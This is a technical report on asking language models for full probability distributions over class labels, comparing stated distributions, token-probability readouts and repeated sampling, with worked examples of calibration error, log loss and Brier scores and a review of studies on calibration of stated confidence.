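# Asking language models for full probability distributions over class labels, and whether the answers are coherent

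## What it means to ask a language model for a class distribution

Text classification is the task of sorting pieces of text into a fixed list of classes, such as topics of news stories, intents behind commands to a voice assistant, or sentiments of reviews. This list is called the label set. For the review "Good food, slow service", the label set might be positive, neutral and negative. A classifier can name just one of these labels, which is enough for many purposes. But someone who has to decide which reviews need a human reader would rather have a probability for every label, because they would handle "positive, 0.95" differently from "positive, 0.45".

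An ordinary neural classifier produces such probabilities by construction. Its last layer computes one score per label (a logit), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With K labels and scores z₁ to z_K, label k gets

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

Exponentials are always positive, and dividing each by their total makes the results sum to one. If the network gives the review scores of 2.0 for positive, 0.5 for neutral and −0.5 for negative, the exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.61, and the probabilities are 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. The output is always a distribution over these three labels, even if the network has learned its task badly, but the probabilities may not be accurate. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the softmax probabilities of modern networks were often well above the networks'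 accuracy.

A chat model returns text. It has a softmax inside it as well, but this one runs over tokens (words and pieces of words) and gives the probability of each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a reply made up of the tokens w₁ to w_n gives the probability of the whole reply:

$$P(\text{reply}) = P(w_1 \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(w_2 \mid \text{prompt}, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1})$$

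Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that this is the only confidence signal a language model has by construction. But it is a distribution over strings, and each of the three labels can be expressed by many strings. "Positive", "positive." and "The reviewer mostly liked it" all put the review in the same class, so the probability of that class is split among them. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, distinguish uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim from uncertainty about the claim itself. If a claim has many paraphrases, every one of them can have a low probability.

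*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adding a synonym of an existing option to a multiple-choice question. A sensible model splits its probability between the two, so each looks less likely than before, even though there is no new information about the answer. This problem is much smaller when every answer is a single token, because the next-token probabilities then give a distribution over the choices. Someone still has to decide which tokens stand for which label, and many commercial services return only the text, not the probabilities.

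### Three ways to obtain a distribution

A user can ask the model to write a probability for each label, which gives a *stated distribution* (papers usually say "verbalized probability distribution"). A user who can see the model's token probabilities can compute class probabilities from the tokens that name the labels, which gives a *token readout*. A user can also ask the same question many times and calculate the share of replies that name each label, which gives a *sampled distribution*.

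*Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a stated distribution. For a message that begins "im feeling quite sad and sorry for myself", the distribution is 0.8 for sadness, 0.05 each for joy, love, anger and fear, and 0.0 for surprise.

Most of the literature studies *stated confidence*, a single number the model writes for how likely its chosen answer is to be right, rather than a full distribution. With two labels, that number also determines the probability of the other label. With three, "positive, 0.7" leaves 0.3 unassigned between neutral and negative, and with sixty intents the remainder could be divided among the other labels in almost any way. In an intermediate format, the model lists its few best guesses with a probability for each. This format doesn't force the probabilities to have a valid total,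 and *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) shows an example in which two guesses add up to 110%.

### Valid, coherent and good

Three things can go wrong with a stated distribution, and it helps to keep them apart from the start.

An answer is *valid* if a program can parse it, it names exactly the allowed labels, and its numbers are non-negative and sum to one within a tolerance declared in advance. "Positive 0.6, mixed 0.4" fails because "mixed" is not in the label set. "Positive 0.7, neutral 0.3, negative 0.2" fails because the total is 1.2. A researcher can repair the second failure by renormalising, which means dividing each number by the total. This gives 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17, a valid list, but not the numbers the model wrote. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, renormalise when a model's probabilities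 for a question's options do not sum to one.

*Coherence* is stricter than validity. It requires all the probabilities a model gives, within one answer and across related questions, to agree with the rules of probability. Suppose a model gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.1 for the restaurant review and then, in a fresh conversation, puts the chance that the same review is negative at 0.4. Both answers may be valid, but they can't both be the model's probability that the review is negative.

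A model can pass both tests and still be useless. Suppose it gives positive 0.98, neutral 0.01 and negative 0.01 for every review, and answers every related question to match. Its answers are valid and coherent, but they don't help the user tell one review from another. To judge whether the probabilities are good, we have to compare them with something outside the model, and for class labels there are two candidates.

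Suppose a model gives the review "Good food, slow service" probabilities of 0.5 for positive, 0.3 for neutral and 0.2 for negative. One can read these numbers as the chance that each label is correct. This reading assumes that a correct label exists, perhaps based on the star rating the reviewer left, and the 0.5 is calibrated if about half of all reviews that get 0.5 for positive turn out to be positive. One can also read the numbers as a prediction that, of a hundred readers, fifty would choose positive, thirty neutral and twenty negative. The shares of readers who choose each label are called the *human label distribution*. On this reading there need not be a correct label, and one can check the prediction on this single review with enough annotators.

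The distinction is easy to miss because many datasets use the annotators' majority vote as the "correct" label. The usual scores evaluate each probability as the chance that a label is correct, so this report covers them first.

### Calibration, and three scores on five predictions

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the standard example, used by Guo and colleagues, a classifier makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, and about 80 should be right. For a full distribution, one must also specify which probabilities have to match, and Pavlovic (2025) describes the options in *Understanding Model Calibration*. *Confidence calibration* concerns only the top label's probability. *Class-wise calibration* tests each label separately. *Multi-class calibration*, the strictest, requires that among all texts that receive the vector 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, the three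 labels occur 10%, 20% and 70% of the time. One would want multi-class calibration from a stated distribution, but it is hard to test because few texts receive exactly the same vector.

The table holds five invented predictions, with the numbers needed for the scores.

| Review | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Correct label | Top label right? | −ln(probability of correct label) | Squared distance |
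|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | positive | yes | 0.36 | 0.140 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | neutral | no | 1.61 | 1.140 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | positive | yes | 0.11 | 0.015 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | negative | yes | 0.11 | 0.015 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | positive | no | 1.20 | 0.780 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the predictions into bins by the probability of the top label, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

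$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With bins of width 0.2, E is the only prediction between 0.4 and 0.6, and its bin has confidence 0.5, accuracy 0 and a gap of 0.5. A and B share the next bin, with confidence 0.7, accuracy 0.5 and a gap of 0.2. C and D share the last bin, with confidence 0.9, accuracy 1 and a gap of 0.1. So ECE is (1/5)(0.5) + (2/5)(0.2) + (2/5)(0.1) = 0.22. Putting the same five predictions in a single bin gives an average confidence of 0.74 and an accuracy of 0.6, which lowers ECE to 0.14.

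**Log loss**, also known as negative log-likelihood, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, averaged over cases:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i(y_i)$$

The log loss here is 0.68. Always writing one third for each label would give 1.10. If a model writes 0 for the correct label, the log loss is infinite. This is a practical problem with text answers because models do write zeros, as the example above shows for surprise. Whoever computes the score then has to replace the zero with a small number, and the choice of that number can change the average considerably.

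**The Brier score** is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_{ik} - y_{ik}\bigr)^2$$

For review A the score is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. The average over the five reviews is 0.42, compared with 0.67 for giving every class a probability of one third. Papers on stated confidence use a two-outcome form, which takes only the top probability and whether the answer was right. On the same five predictions it gives 0.17. The two-outcome form runs from 0 to 1 and the full form from 0 to 2, so a reader needs to know which one a paper reports before comparing scores.

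These scores measure different things, as a small change to the example shows. Swapping the two lower probabilities for review B gives positive 0.20 and neutral, the correct label, 0.10. Log loss rises to 0.81 and the Brier score to 0.46, but ECE stays at 0.22 because it depends only on top labels. This is a serious limitation of ECE for anyone interested in the whole distribution.

ECE is also easy to game. If the model gave the same five top labels with a confidence of 0.6 for each, ECE would be exactly zero, because three of the five are right. But the confidences would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, and the two-outcome Brier score would worsen from 0.17 to 0.24. Unlike ECE, the Brier score and log loss are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probabilities. ECE remains popular because it is easy to understand as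 the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it is best read alongside one of the other two.

### When the correct label is a majority vote

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed that when people disagree about the label, ECE penalizes even an "oracle" classifier that reproduces the annotators' vote shares exactly. If 60 of 100 people choose one label, the oracle gives it a probability of 0.6. Because that label is also the majority label, the oracle's top choice always counts as correct. Its accuracy is therefore 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever people disagree, and ECE counts the difference as error.

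The authors then measured the effect on part of ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The oracle's ECE was 0.25. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older kind of text classifier with 74% accuracy, scored an apparently better 0.14. Temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens a classifier's probabilities with one fitted number, then cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03. Its average distance from the human vote shares hardly moved, from 0.26 to 0.22. (The distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions.)

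The size of the effect is partly due to the dataset, which was built from items on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed. When nearly everyone chooses the same label, the vote shares are close to 0 and 1, and the two targets are almost the same. On contested texts, a low ECE is poor evidence that a model's distribution resembles the spread of human opinion.

### Earlier work: confidence in a single answer

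Researchers first got language models to write probabilities as text by training them to do it. In 2022 Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence, in words or as a percentage, after each answer to an arithmetic problem. The target confidence for each problem was GPT-3's own success rate on problems of that type. After training on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, they tested the model on other kinds of question, and the skill carried over only in part. On questions with several possible correct answers, the written numbers had a two-outcome Brier score of 0.22, better than the 0.37 for the probability of the answer's tokens and the 0.34 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, the written numbers scored 0.155, about the same as a constant guess and worse than the 0.104 for token probabilities.

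A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, dropped the training and prompted chat models for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They compared this stated probability with the share of ten repeated answers that agreed with the most common one. The stated probability was usually better calibrated on three sets of factual questions, often with about half the ECE. For GPT-3.5, ECE fell from 0.140 to 0.068 on trivia questions. On science questions, asking for a single guess barely lowered it (0.256 to 0.234), but asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered it to 0.065. This suggests that asking for a full distribution may also help, since the gain came from making the model write out alternatives. They squared the gaps when computing ECE, so their values are not directly comparable with those from other work.

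Xiong, Hu and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023, published 2024). Across eight datasets, many of them reasoning tasks, stated confidences clustered between 80% and 100%, mostly in multiples of five, and accuracy was far lower. Average ECE was 0.377 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for GPT-4. Their results also showed the weakness of ECE described above. With step-by-step reasoning on school mathematics, GPT-4 got 93.6% of answers right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, even though its stated confidence gave no way to tell wrong answers from right ones. These findings don't really contradict Tian and colleagues, since a stated confidence can be better than a rival estimate and still be much too high. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) were also pessimistic, at least about open models such as LLaMA and Mistral, and recommended fine-tuning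 on about a thousand graded answers.

Those results come from older models, and newer ones can be either overconfident or underconfident. Michael and colleagues found that eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 four-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident throughout, while five models had worse Brier scores than they would have had by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence.

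On the much harder task of naming a text's author, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 15% confidence and 17% accuracy, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence and 5% accuracy. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of resolving 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved about 10%. Task difficulty seems to matter at least as much for calibration as the model's age. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in developers' own reports for nine recent model families.

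All of this work scores confidence in one answer. Even Michael and colleagues collected a probability for every option of their multiple-choice questions but computed calibration only from the favoured option.

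## The case for asking the model to write out the whole distribution

Asking for the whole distribution works with any chat model, including those whose providers return only text. One call gives a number for every label, whereas estimating the distribution by sampling takes many calls. Proponents also argue that a model will be less overconfident about the label it ranks highest if it has to put a number on every alternative. Ante Wang and colleagues trace the idea of asking for several guesses to psychological research in which people had to consider the opposite of their own view.

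### A prompt for two, six and sixty labels

Cheng Wang and colleagues, who published the sadness example quoted earlier, believed in 2024 that they were the first to study full distributions over class labels. They used Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral 8×7B, without training the models or showing them worked examples. Their prompt for film reviews has five instructions.

The first instruction is to give "a binary sentiment label (positive or negative)" for the text. The second is to assign "a confidence score (between 0 and 1.0)" to that label. The third is to give "ONLY the probability distribution over the sentiment labels". The fourth is to leave out any other words or explanation, and the fifth is to format the answer as a Python dict, a list of names and values in curly braces that a program can read directly.

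The paper uses this order so that the steps go from easy to hard, starting with a label, then one number, then all the numbers. It reports better accuracy and tidier replies but gives no figures. The design is slightly odd because the later instructions forbid the model to write down the label or the confidence. The first two steps therefore never appear in the reply, and the model can't build on them as it would on written reasoning. Any benefit from these steps can come only from their wording in the prompt.

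The prompt also doesn't specify that the numbers must sum to one. The words "probability distribution" imply it, and the Claude models' numbers nearly always summed to one on the shorter label sets.

The prompt for six emotions differs from the prompt for two sentiments only in its first instruction, which lists the six names, and its third, which mentions "the 6 emotion labels". The prompt for voice assistant commands makes the same changes for sixty intents. These intents are identifiers such as "alarm_set" and "qa_factoid", which the prompt doesn't define, so the model has only the names to tell "iot_hue_lightdim" from "iot_hue_lightchange". For "lower all volume on speakers please", the sample output gives 0.99 to "audio_volume_down", 0.01 to "audio_volume_mute" and 0.0 to "audio_volume_other". The printed example omits the remaining intents.

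Unless told otherwise, the models mostly wrote multiples of 0.1. These are too coarse for sixty labels, where an even split would give each label about 0.017. They are also inconvenient with two labels, because if hundreds of reviews all get exactly 0.9, no threshold can separate them. When Claude 3 was asked for two decimals on the film reviews, the values spread out and accuracy hardly changed (94.2% with one decimal, 94.6% with two). ECE after temperature scaling was slightly worse, at 1.8% instead of 1.0%.

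Some replies were unusable because the model declined to judge a text's sentiment or added extra words. Those prompts were rerun, sometimes with slightly different wording, and cases that still failed were dropped. More recent prompts are stricter. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) asks for JSON, another machine-readable format, with exactly the allowed labels and values that have up to four decimals and sum to one.

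### One confidence, two guesses or a distribution

Cheng Wang and colleagues showed that models can write distributions, but they did not test whether these are better than a single stated confidence. Ante Wang and colleagues made that comparison in 2025, on questions rather than class labels. They used three prompts, each of which lets the model reason step by step before it writes its final JSON:

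- The single-confidence prompt asks for one answer and a number between 0 and 1.
- The two-guess prompt asks for the two best answers and a probability for each.
- The distribution prompt asks for a probability for every possible answer and says that the probabilities must sum to one. On open questions, the model proposes the candidates itself and must add "None of the above" to cover anything it has not listed.

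For the last two prompts, the candidate with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

The multiple-choice questions came from two medical tests, MedQA and the much harder MedXpertQA, and from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. The open questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and from MedCaseReasoning, which asks for diagnoses. The next table gives averages over the tests in each group. The Brier scores use the two-outcome form.

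| Model | Prompt | Multiple choice: accuracy | Brier | ECE | Open: accuracy | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Single confidence | 0.535 | 0.426 | 0.425 | 0.303 | 0.609 | 0.630 |
| Qwen3-4B | Two guesses | 0.545 | 0.392 | 0.393 | 0.310 | 0.539 | 0.570 |
| Qwen3-4B | Distribution | 0.545 | 0.247 | 0.202 | 0.324 | 0.333 | 0.331 |
| GPT-4.1 | Single confidence | 0.720 | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.672 | 0.288 | 0.277 |
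| GPT-4.1 | Two guesses | 0.713 | 0.197 | 0.178 | 0.648 | 0.240 | 0.186 |
| GPT-4.1 | Distribution | 0.714 | 0.163 | 0.136 | 0.669 | 0.210 | 0.100 |

Asking for the full distribution gives the best Brier score and ECE in every comparison, and accuracy stays within about two percentage points of what the models achieve when they aren't asked for confidence. The methods rank in the same order for Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.

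However, an overconfident model can reduce its ECE just by lowering all its confidences, without getting any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures that separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and lowering all the confidences by the same rule doesn't change the score. On multiple choice, asking for a distribution instead of a single confidence cut Qwen3-4B's ECE by more than half but raised its AUROC only from 0.658 to 0.670, so most of the ECE improvement must have come from generally lower confidences. GPT-4.1's AUROC rose more, from 0.648 to 0.760, but asking for two guesses was enough to raise it to 0.734.

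In one of the paper's worked examples, Qwen3-4B had to choose among nine options about advertising rules. With the single-confidence prompt, it gave option I a confidence of 0.98. With the two-guess prompt, it gave I 0.95 and H 0.35, which add up to 1.30. With the distribution prompt, it wrote a draft that gave I 0.60 and added up to 1.15. It then wrote that the total was too high and cut the five weakest options from 0.05 to 0.02 each to reach 1.00. The paper presents this as more careful reasoning, but the correction changed only options that the model had already rated as unlikely. The 0.60 for I was already in the draft. If option I is correct, 0.98 gets a better Brier score than 0.60. Lower confidence gives a better average score across many questions only if the model is wrong fairly often.

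Proponents also say that the method takes little computation. It does need few calls, though they acknowledge that a distribution takes more tokens per reply than a single confidence. They compared the prompts at equal computation on MMLU-Pro, where they sampled up to 16 replies per question, added up the confidences each answer received, and normalised the totals. The distribution prompt matched the best Brier score of the strongest competing prompt with nearly six times less computation. So a user who can sample repeatedly may still do well to ask for a distribution each time.

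### Which parts of the prompt matter

In an ablation of the distribution prompt, removing "None of the above" raised Qwen3-4B's ECE on open questions from 0.331 to 0.501, and GPT-4.1's from 0.100 to 0.126. This makes sense, because a model that must divide all the probability among the listed candidates can't express that the right answer may not be among them. A weaker model misses the right answer more often, so its calibration suffers more.

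Next they kept the full list of options but dropped the instruction that the numbers must sum to one. They also normalised the answers to this looser prompt by hand. The table below gives the ECE for each multiple-choice test.

| Model and test | Single confidence | Two guesses | Distribution | All options, no sum-to-one instruction | Same answers, normalised by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MedQA | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.044 | 0.180 | 0.097 |
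| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 0.243 | 0.230 | 0.091 | 0.239 | 0.124 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedXpertQA | 0.808 | 0.768 | 0.472 | 0.753 | 0.215 |
| GPT-4.1, MedQA | 0.053 | 0.041 | 0.073 | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.172 | 0.092 | 0.045 | 0.164 | 0.129 |
| GPT-4.1, MedXpertQA | 0.564 | 0.402 | 0.290 | 0.472 | 0.115 |

For Qwen3-4B, listing every option without the sum-to-one instruction works about as well as asking for two guesses, and almost all of the remaining gain comes from requiring the numbers to form a distribution. This weakens the claim that the benefit comes from considering alternatives, since the looser prompt also makes the model consider all of them. A longer single-confidence prompt from earlier work told the model to consider alternative approaches and list its uncertainties. With it, GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.301 on HotpotQA and 0.349 on MedCaseReasoning, worse than with the short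 single-confidence prompt (0.290 and 0.263) and far worse than with the distribution (0.170 and 0.030).

On multiple choice, hand normalisation gave a lower average ECE than the model's own distributions, at 0.145 against 0.202 for Qwen3-4B and 0.109 against 0.136 for GPT-4.1. This advantage came entirely from MedXpertQA, on which GPT-4.1 got about 40% of answers right and Qwen3-4B only about 17%. According to the paper, the models give the options similar numbers on such hard questions, so dividing by the total greatly lowers the top one. On MedQA and MMLU-Pro, both models did better when they made the numbers sum to one themselves. Hand normalisation also lowered AUROC on average, most clearly on the open questions, where GPT-4.1's fell from 0.718 to 0.674. This is decent evidence that the model's own adjustment improves the numbers in ways that dividing by the total does not.

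Spreading probability over alternatives helps correct an overconfident model, but it can make a well-calibrated model underconfident, which is a risk on easy classification tasks. GPT-4.1 got 94% of MedQA questions right, and its distribution was worse calibrated than a single confidence, with an ECE of 0.073. Overconfidence alone can't push ECE above the share of wrong answers, which was 0.06, so some of the error must be underconfidence. DeepSeek-V3 was also worse calibrated on MedQA when it gave a distribution, with an ECE of 0.096 compared with 0.029 for a single confidence.

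### Training a model to write distributions

The authors then asked whether training would remove the differences between the prompts. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several replies to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They took the reward from earlier work on single confidences:

$$r = y - (c - y)^2$$

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the confidence in it. A right answer at 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong answer at 0.9 costs 0.81. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

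$$p\,\bigl[1-(1-c)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,c^2 = 2pc - c^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence c equals p, the probability that its answer is right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 when the model states 0.7, but only 0.40 when it states 1.0. At c = p the expected reward is p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, rather than a worse answer with an accurately low confidence.

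For distributions, an added rule gives a score of −1 to any list of probabilities that does not sum to one. This is also the score for a wrong answer given with complete confidence, the lowest a valid reply can get.

Training used questions from MedQA and HotpotQA, and testing used all five datasets. After training, Qwen3-4B's average expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice questions was 0.318 with a single confidence, 0.261 with two guesses and 0.180 with a distribution. On open questions, it was 0.254, 0.153 and 0.093. Accuracy was almost the same for all three. On the datasets used for training, the three prompts had similar ECEs (0.054, 0.045 and 0.029 on HotpotQA). The distribution helped mainly on other datasets, such as MMLU-Pro, where the ECEs were 0.174, 0.155 and 0.052. A user with plenty of labelled examples of their own task may therefore gain little from asking for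 a distribution.

The reward depends only on the top probability, which is a limitation for classification. A distribution of 0.7, 0.3, 0.0 gets the same reward as 0.7, 0.15, 0.15, whichever of the other answers was more plausible. The paper also reports the full Brier score, which covers the whole list. Training improved Qwen3-4B's score from 0.387 to 0.347 on MedQA and from 0.452 to 0.435 on MMLU-Pro, so the rest of the list got no worse. On MedXpertQA, the score improved only from 1.190 to 1.124. Giving K options equal probabilities always scores 1 − 1/K, which is below 1, so the model's distributions on this test were worse than an even split both before and after training.

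### Where the method fails, and whether it carries over to labels

The paper reports one clear failure, on OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad-level problems. Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 0.734 with a single confidence, 0.684 with two guesses and 0.670 with a distribution. ECE worsened in the same order, from 0.239 to 0.281 to 0.305. The paper argues that a model works through such a problem step by step towards one result and has no natural second candidate. Training on other mathematics problems raised accuracy with the distribution to 0.740 and lowered ECE to 0.205.

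Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability is Not Enough*, tried the same three prompts on four sets of competition mathematics with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. On samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, average ECE was about 40% with a single confidence and 32% with either two guesses or a full distribution. The full distribution was therefore still better calibrated than a single confidence, but no longer better than two guesses. All three prompts also lowered accuracy compared with plain reasoning.

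Classification with a fixed label set avoids the main cause of the olympiad failure, because the prompt supplies every alternative and the model doesn't have to think up any. "None of the above" is also unnecessary if the label set is complete. But in question answering, distributions helped most where models were badly overconfident, and some classification tasks are easy. In experiments by Cheng Wang and colleagues, the three models got 93% to 94% of film reviews right, about the accuracy at which GPT-4.1's distributions became too cautious on MedQA. They got only 51% to 55% of the emotions right, so a distribution would probably help more with emotions than with film reviews.

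Another result suggests that weighted alternatives make a model's numbers more moderate whether or not the evidence calls for it. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how likely a statement was, before and after they read a sentence that supported or undermined it. The models gave either one estimate or five estimates with weights summing to one. With five, answers at the extremes of the scale became less common in all fifteen model set-ups, by 7 to 39 percentage points. The new sentence also moved the estimate less in most set-ups, by as much as 14 points on a 100-point scale. The statements had no correct probabilities, so Jhang could not tell which answers were better calibrated. The alternatives were also candidate estimates, not class labels.

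No 2026 study appears to have repeated the comparison between asking for a single confidence, two guesses or a full distribution on sentiment, intent or topic labels. Wang and Li come closest in subject matter. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B write distributions for news sentences (factual, opinion or mixed), online comments (hate speech or not) and protest reports (type of event). They then compared each distribution with the top label from the same answer, so the only difference was how much of the answer they kept.

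Wang and Li compared distributions with top labels by how accurately each let them estimate quantities a researcher might want, such as how much more often left-leaning outlets print opinion than centrist ones. A researcher with human labels for only a hundred sentences can make such an estimate more precise by using the model's answers for the rest. When Wang and Li used the model's answers alone, the distributions gave smaller errors than the top labels in only five of nine combinations of model and dataset. When they used human labels to correct the model's errors, the distributions gave smaller errors in all nine. The reduction in error was 3% to 21% with a simple correction, and 0.6% to 4% with one that learned from the human labels how to use the model's answers. With the second correction, keeping the distributions reduced the human labelling needed by roughly 6% to 12% for news and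 protests when there were few human labels, and by less for hate speech.

The stated probabilities contain information that the top label lacks, even if they are not accurate enough to use on their own. Wang and Li did not test whether a single stated confidence would have provided most of this information.

*SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a similar training experiment with text labels, and its reward covers the whole distribution. It trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to write distributions close to the shares of annotators who chose each label, giving more weight to texts that divided the annotators. On ChaosNLI, the sentence-pair dataset described earlier, this training reduced the distance to those shares from 0.375 to 0.181 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised agreement with the majority label from 60% to 77%. Rewarding the model for putting probability on the majority label instead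 raised agreement to only 70% and increased the distance to 0.477. At least on this dataset, the reward for the full distribution also produced the better classifier.

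## The case for token probabilities or repeated samples instead

The usual objection to written probabilities is that models use so few distinct values. Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs*, pooled eleven two-class datasets, on tasks from sentiment to heart disease, and asked three models to write a probability for each class. Across the datasets, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote 16 distinct values, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen wrote 21, and Amazon's Nova Pro wrote 23. The researchers then had Qwen give only its decision, such as yes or no, and recorded the probability it assigned to that word, which produced 41,671 distinct values.

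Most of the written numbers ended in 0 or 5, whatever the task. Beyazit and colleagues suspect that models learned this from human text, since people also favor round numbers. On this account, the model has a fine-grained internal estimate but rounds it when writing it down, so many different estimates become the same number. Token probabilities would keep the detail. Repeated sampling has the separate advantage of recording which labels the model gives, without relying on the probabilities it writes.

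The rounding matters when someone has to set a threshold. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B for a label and a single confidence on the 872 film reviews of SST-2, a sentiment test. The model used eight confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Suppose a company wants its automatic labels to be at least 98% accurate and sends the least confident cases to human readers. Sending 23.6% of the reviews leaves an accuracy of 97.9%, just short of the target. The next available threshold sends 39.7%, because many reviews have the same confidence and must be sent together.

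### Asking for more digits

Beyazit and colleagues tried several prompts to get finer-grained scores. They asked for scores from 0 to 100, for a coarse score plus a fine one, and for twenty scores in one reply. They also showed the model twenty examples of high-precision scores. None of this changed the number of distinct values much.

Prompting Qwen to calculate more explicitly produced more distinct values but ranked the texts less accurately. The loosest of three prompts told it to pick out features of the text and a function for combining them. A more specific prompt also required a high-precision number for every feature, and the most specific one added a weight for each feature and a written calculation. The number of distinct values rose from 28 to 89 to 179, while AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.748 to 0.663. AUROC here measures how well the values separate positive texts from negative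 ones, not right answers from wrong ones. The extra digits apparently came from arithmetic on weights the model had made up.

Asking for one more decimal is less harmful. In the film-review test by Cheng Wang and colleagues described earlier, a second decimal made Claude 3's ECE slightly worse but cut its maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any single bin, from 52.5% to 10.2%. That drop is less important than it looks, because ECE was only 1.0% with one decimal, and the bin with the 52.5-point gap therefore can't have held more than about 2% of the reviews. The practical gain from the second decimal was a smoother choice of thresholds.

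A large number of distinct values is of little use in itself, as a remedy tried by Beyazit and colleagues shows. They added a random amount to each written probability, too small to lift it past the next value the model had used. On half of their test data, this raised the number of distinct values from 15 to 18,673. They measured the effect on quality with AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flagged texts that are positive) against recall (the share of positive texts that get flagged) as the threshold moves. AUPRC was 0.73 before the noise and 0.72 after it.

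The user gets thousands of new thresholds this way, but the order of the texts within each block is random. So the 41,671 values from Qwen's token probabilities don't prove that the readout contains more information than the written numbers. Testing that requires comparing how well the methods separate the classes.

### Reading probabilities from the label tokens

For a token readout, the user prompts the model for only the label and looks up the model's probabilities for the label's first token. The table below uses invented probabilities for the review "Good food, slow service".

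| Label | Tokens that count towards it | Total | Divided by 0.87 | Second softmax (a mistake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | "positive" 0.52, "Positive" 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Neutral | "neutral" 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Negative | "negative" 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Outside the label set | "mixed" 0.08, all other tokens 0.05 | 0.13 | | |

The steps are:

1. Add up the probabilities of all tokens that stand for the same label. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, count every token that could begin the label, in upper or lower case.
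2. Record the probability that falls outside the label set, which is 0.13 here.
3. Renormalise by dividing each label's total by their sum, 0.87.

The second step matters even though the final numbers look the same without it. Here, the 0.08 on "mixed" suggests that the label set lacks a class that fits this review. In a worse case, the model's most likely answer might begin "The review is…", leaving only 0.005 for all the labels together. The renormalised numbers would still sum to one, so they wouldn't show how little probability the labels had received. Proboszcz and Cichosz reduce this risk in one version of their prompt by writing the beginning of the model's answer, so that the label is the natural next token.

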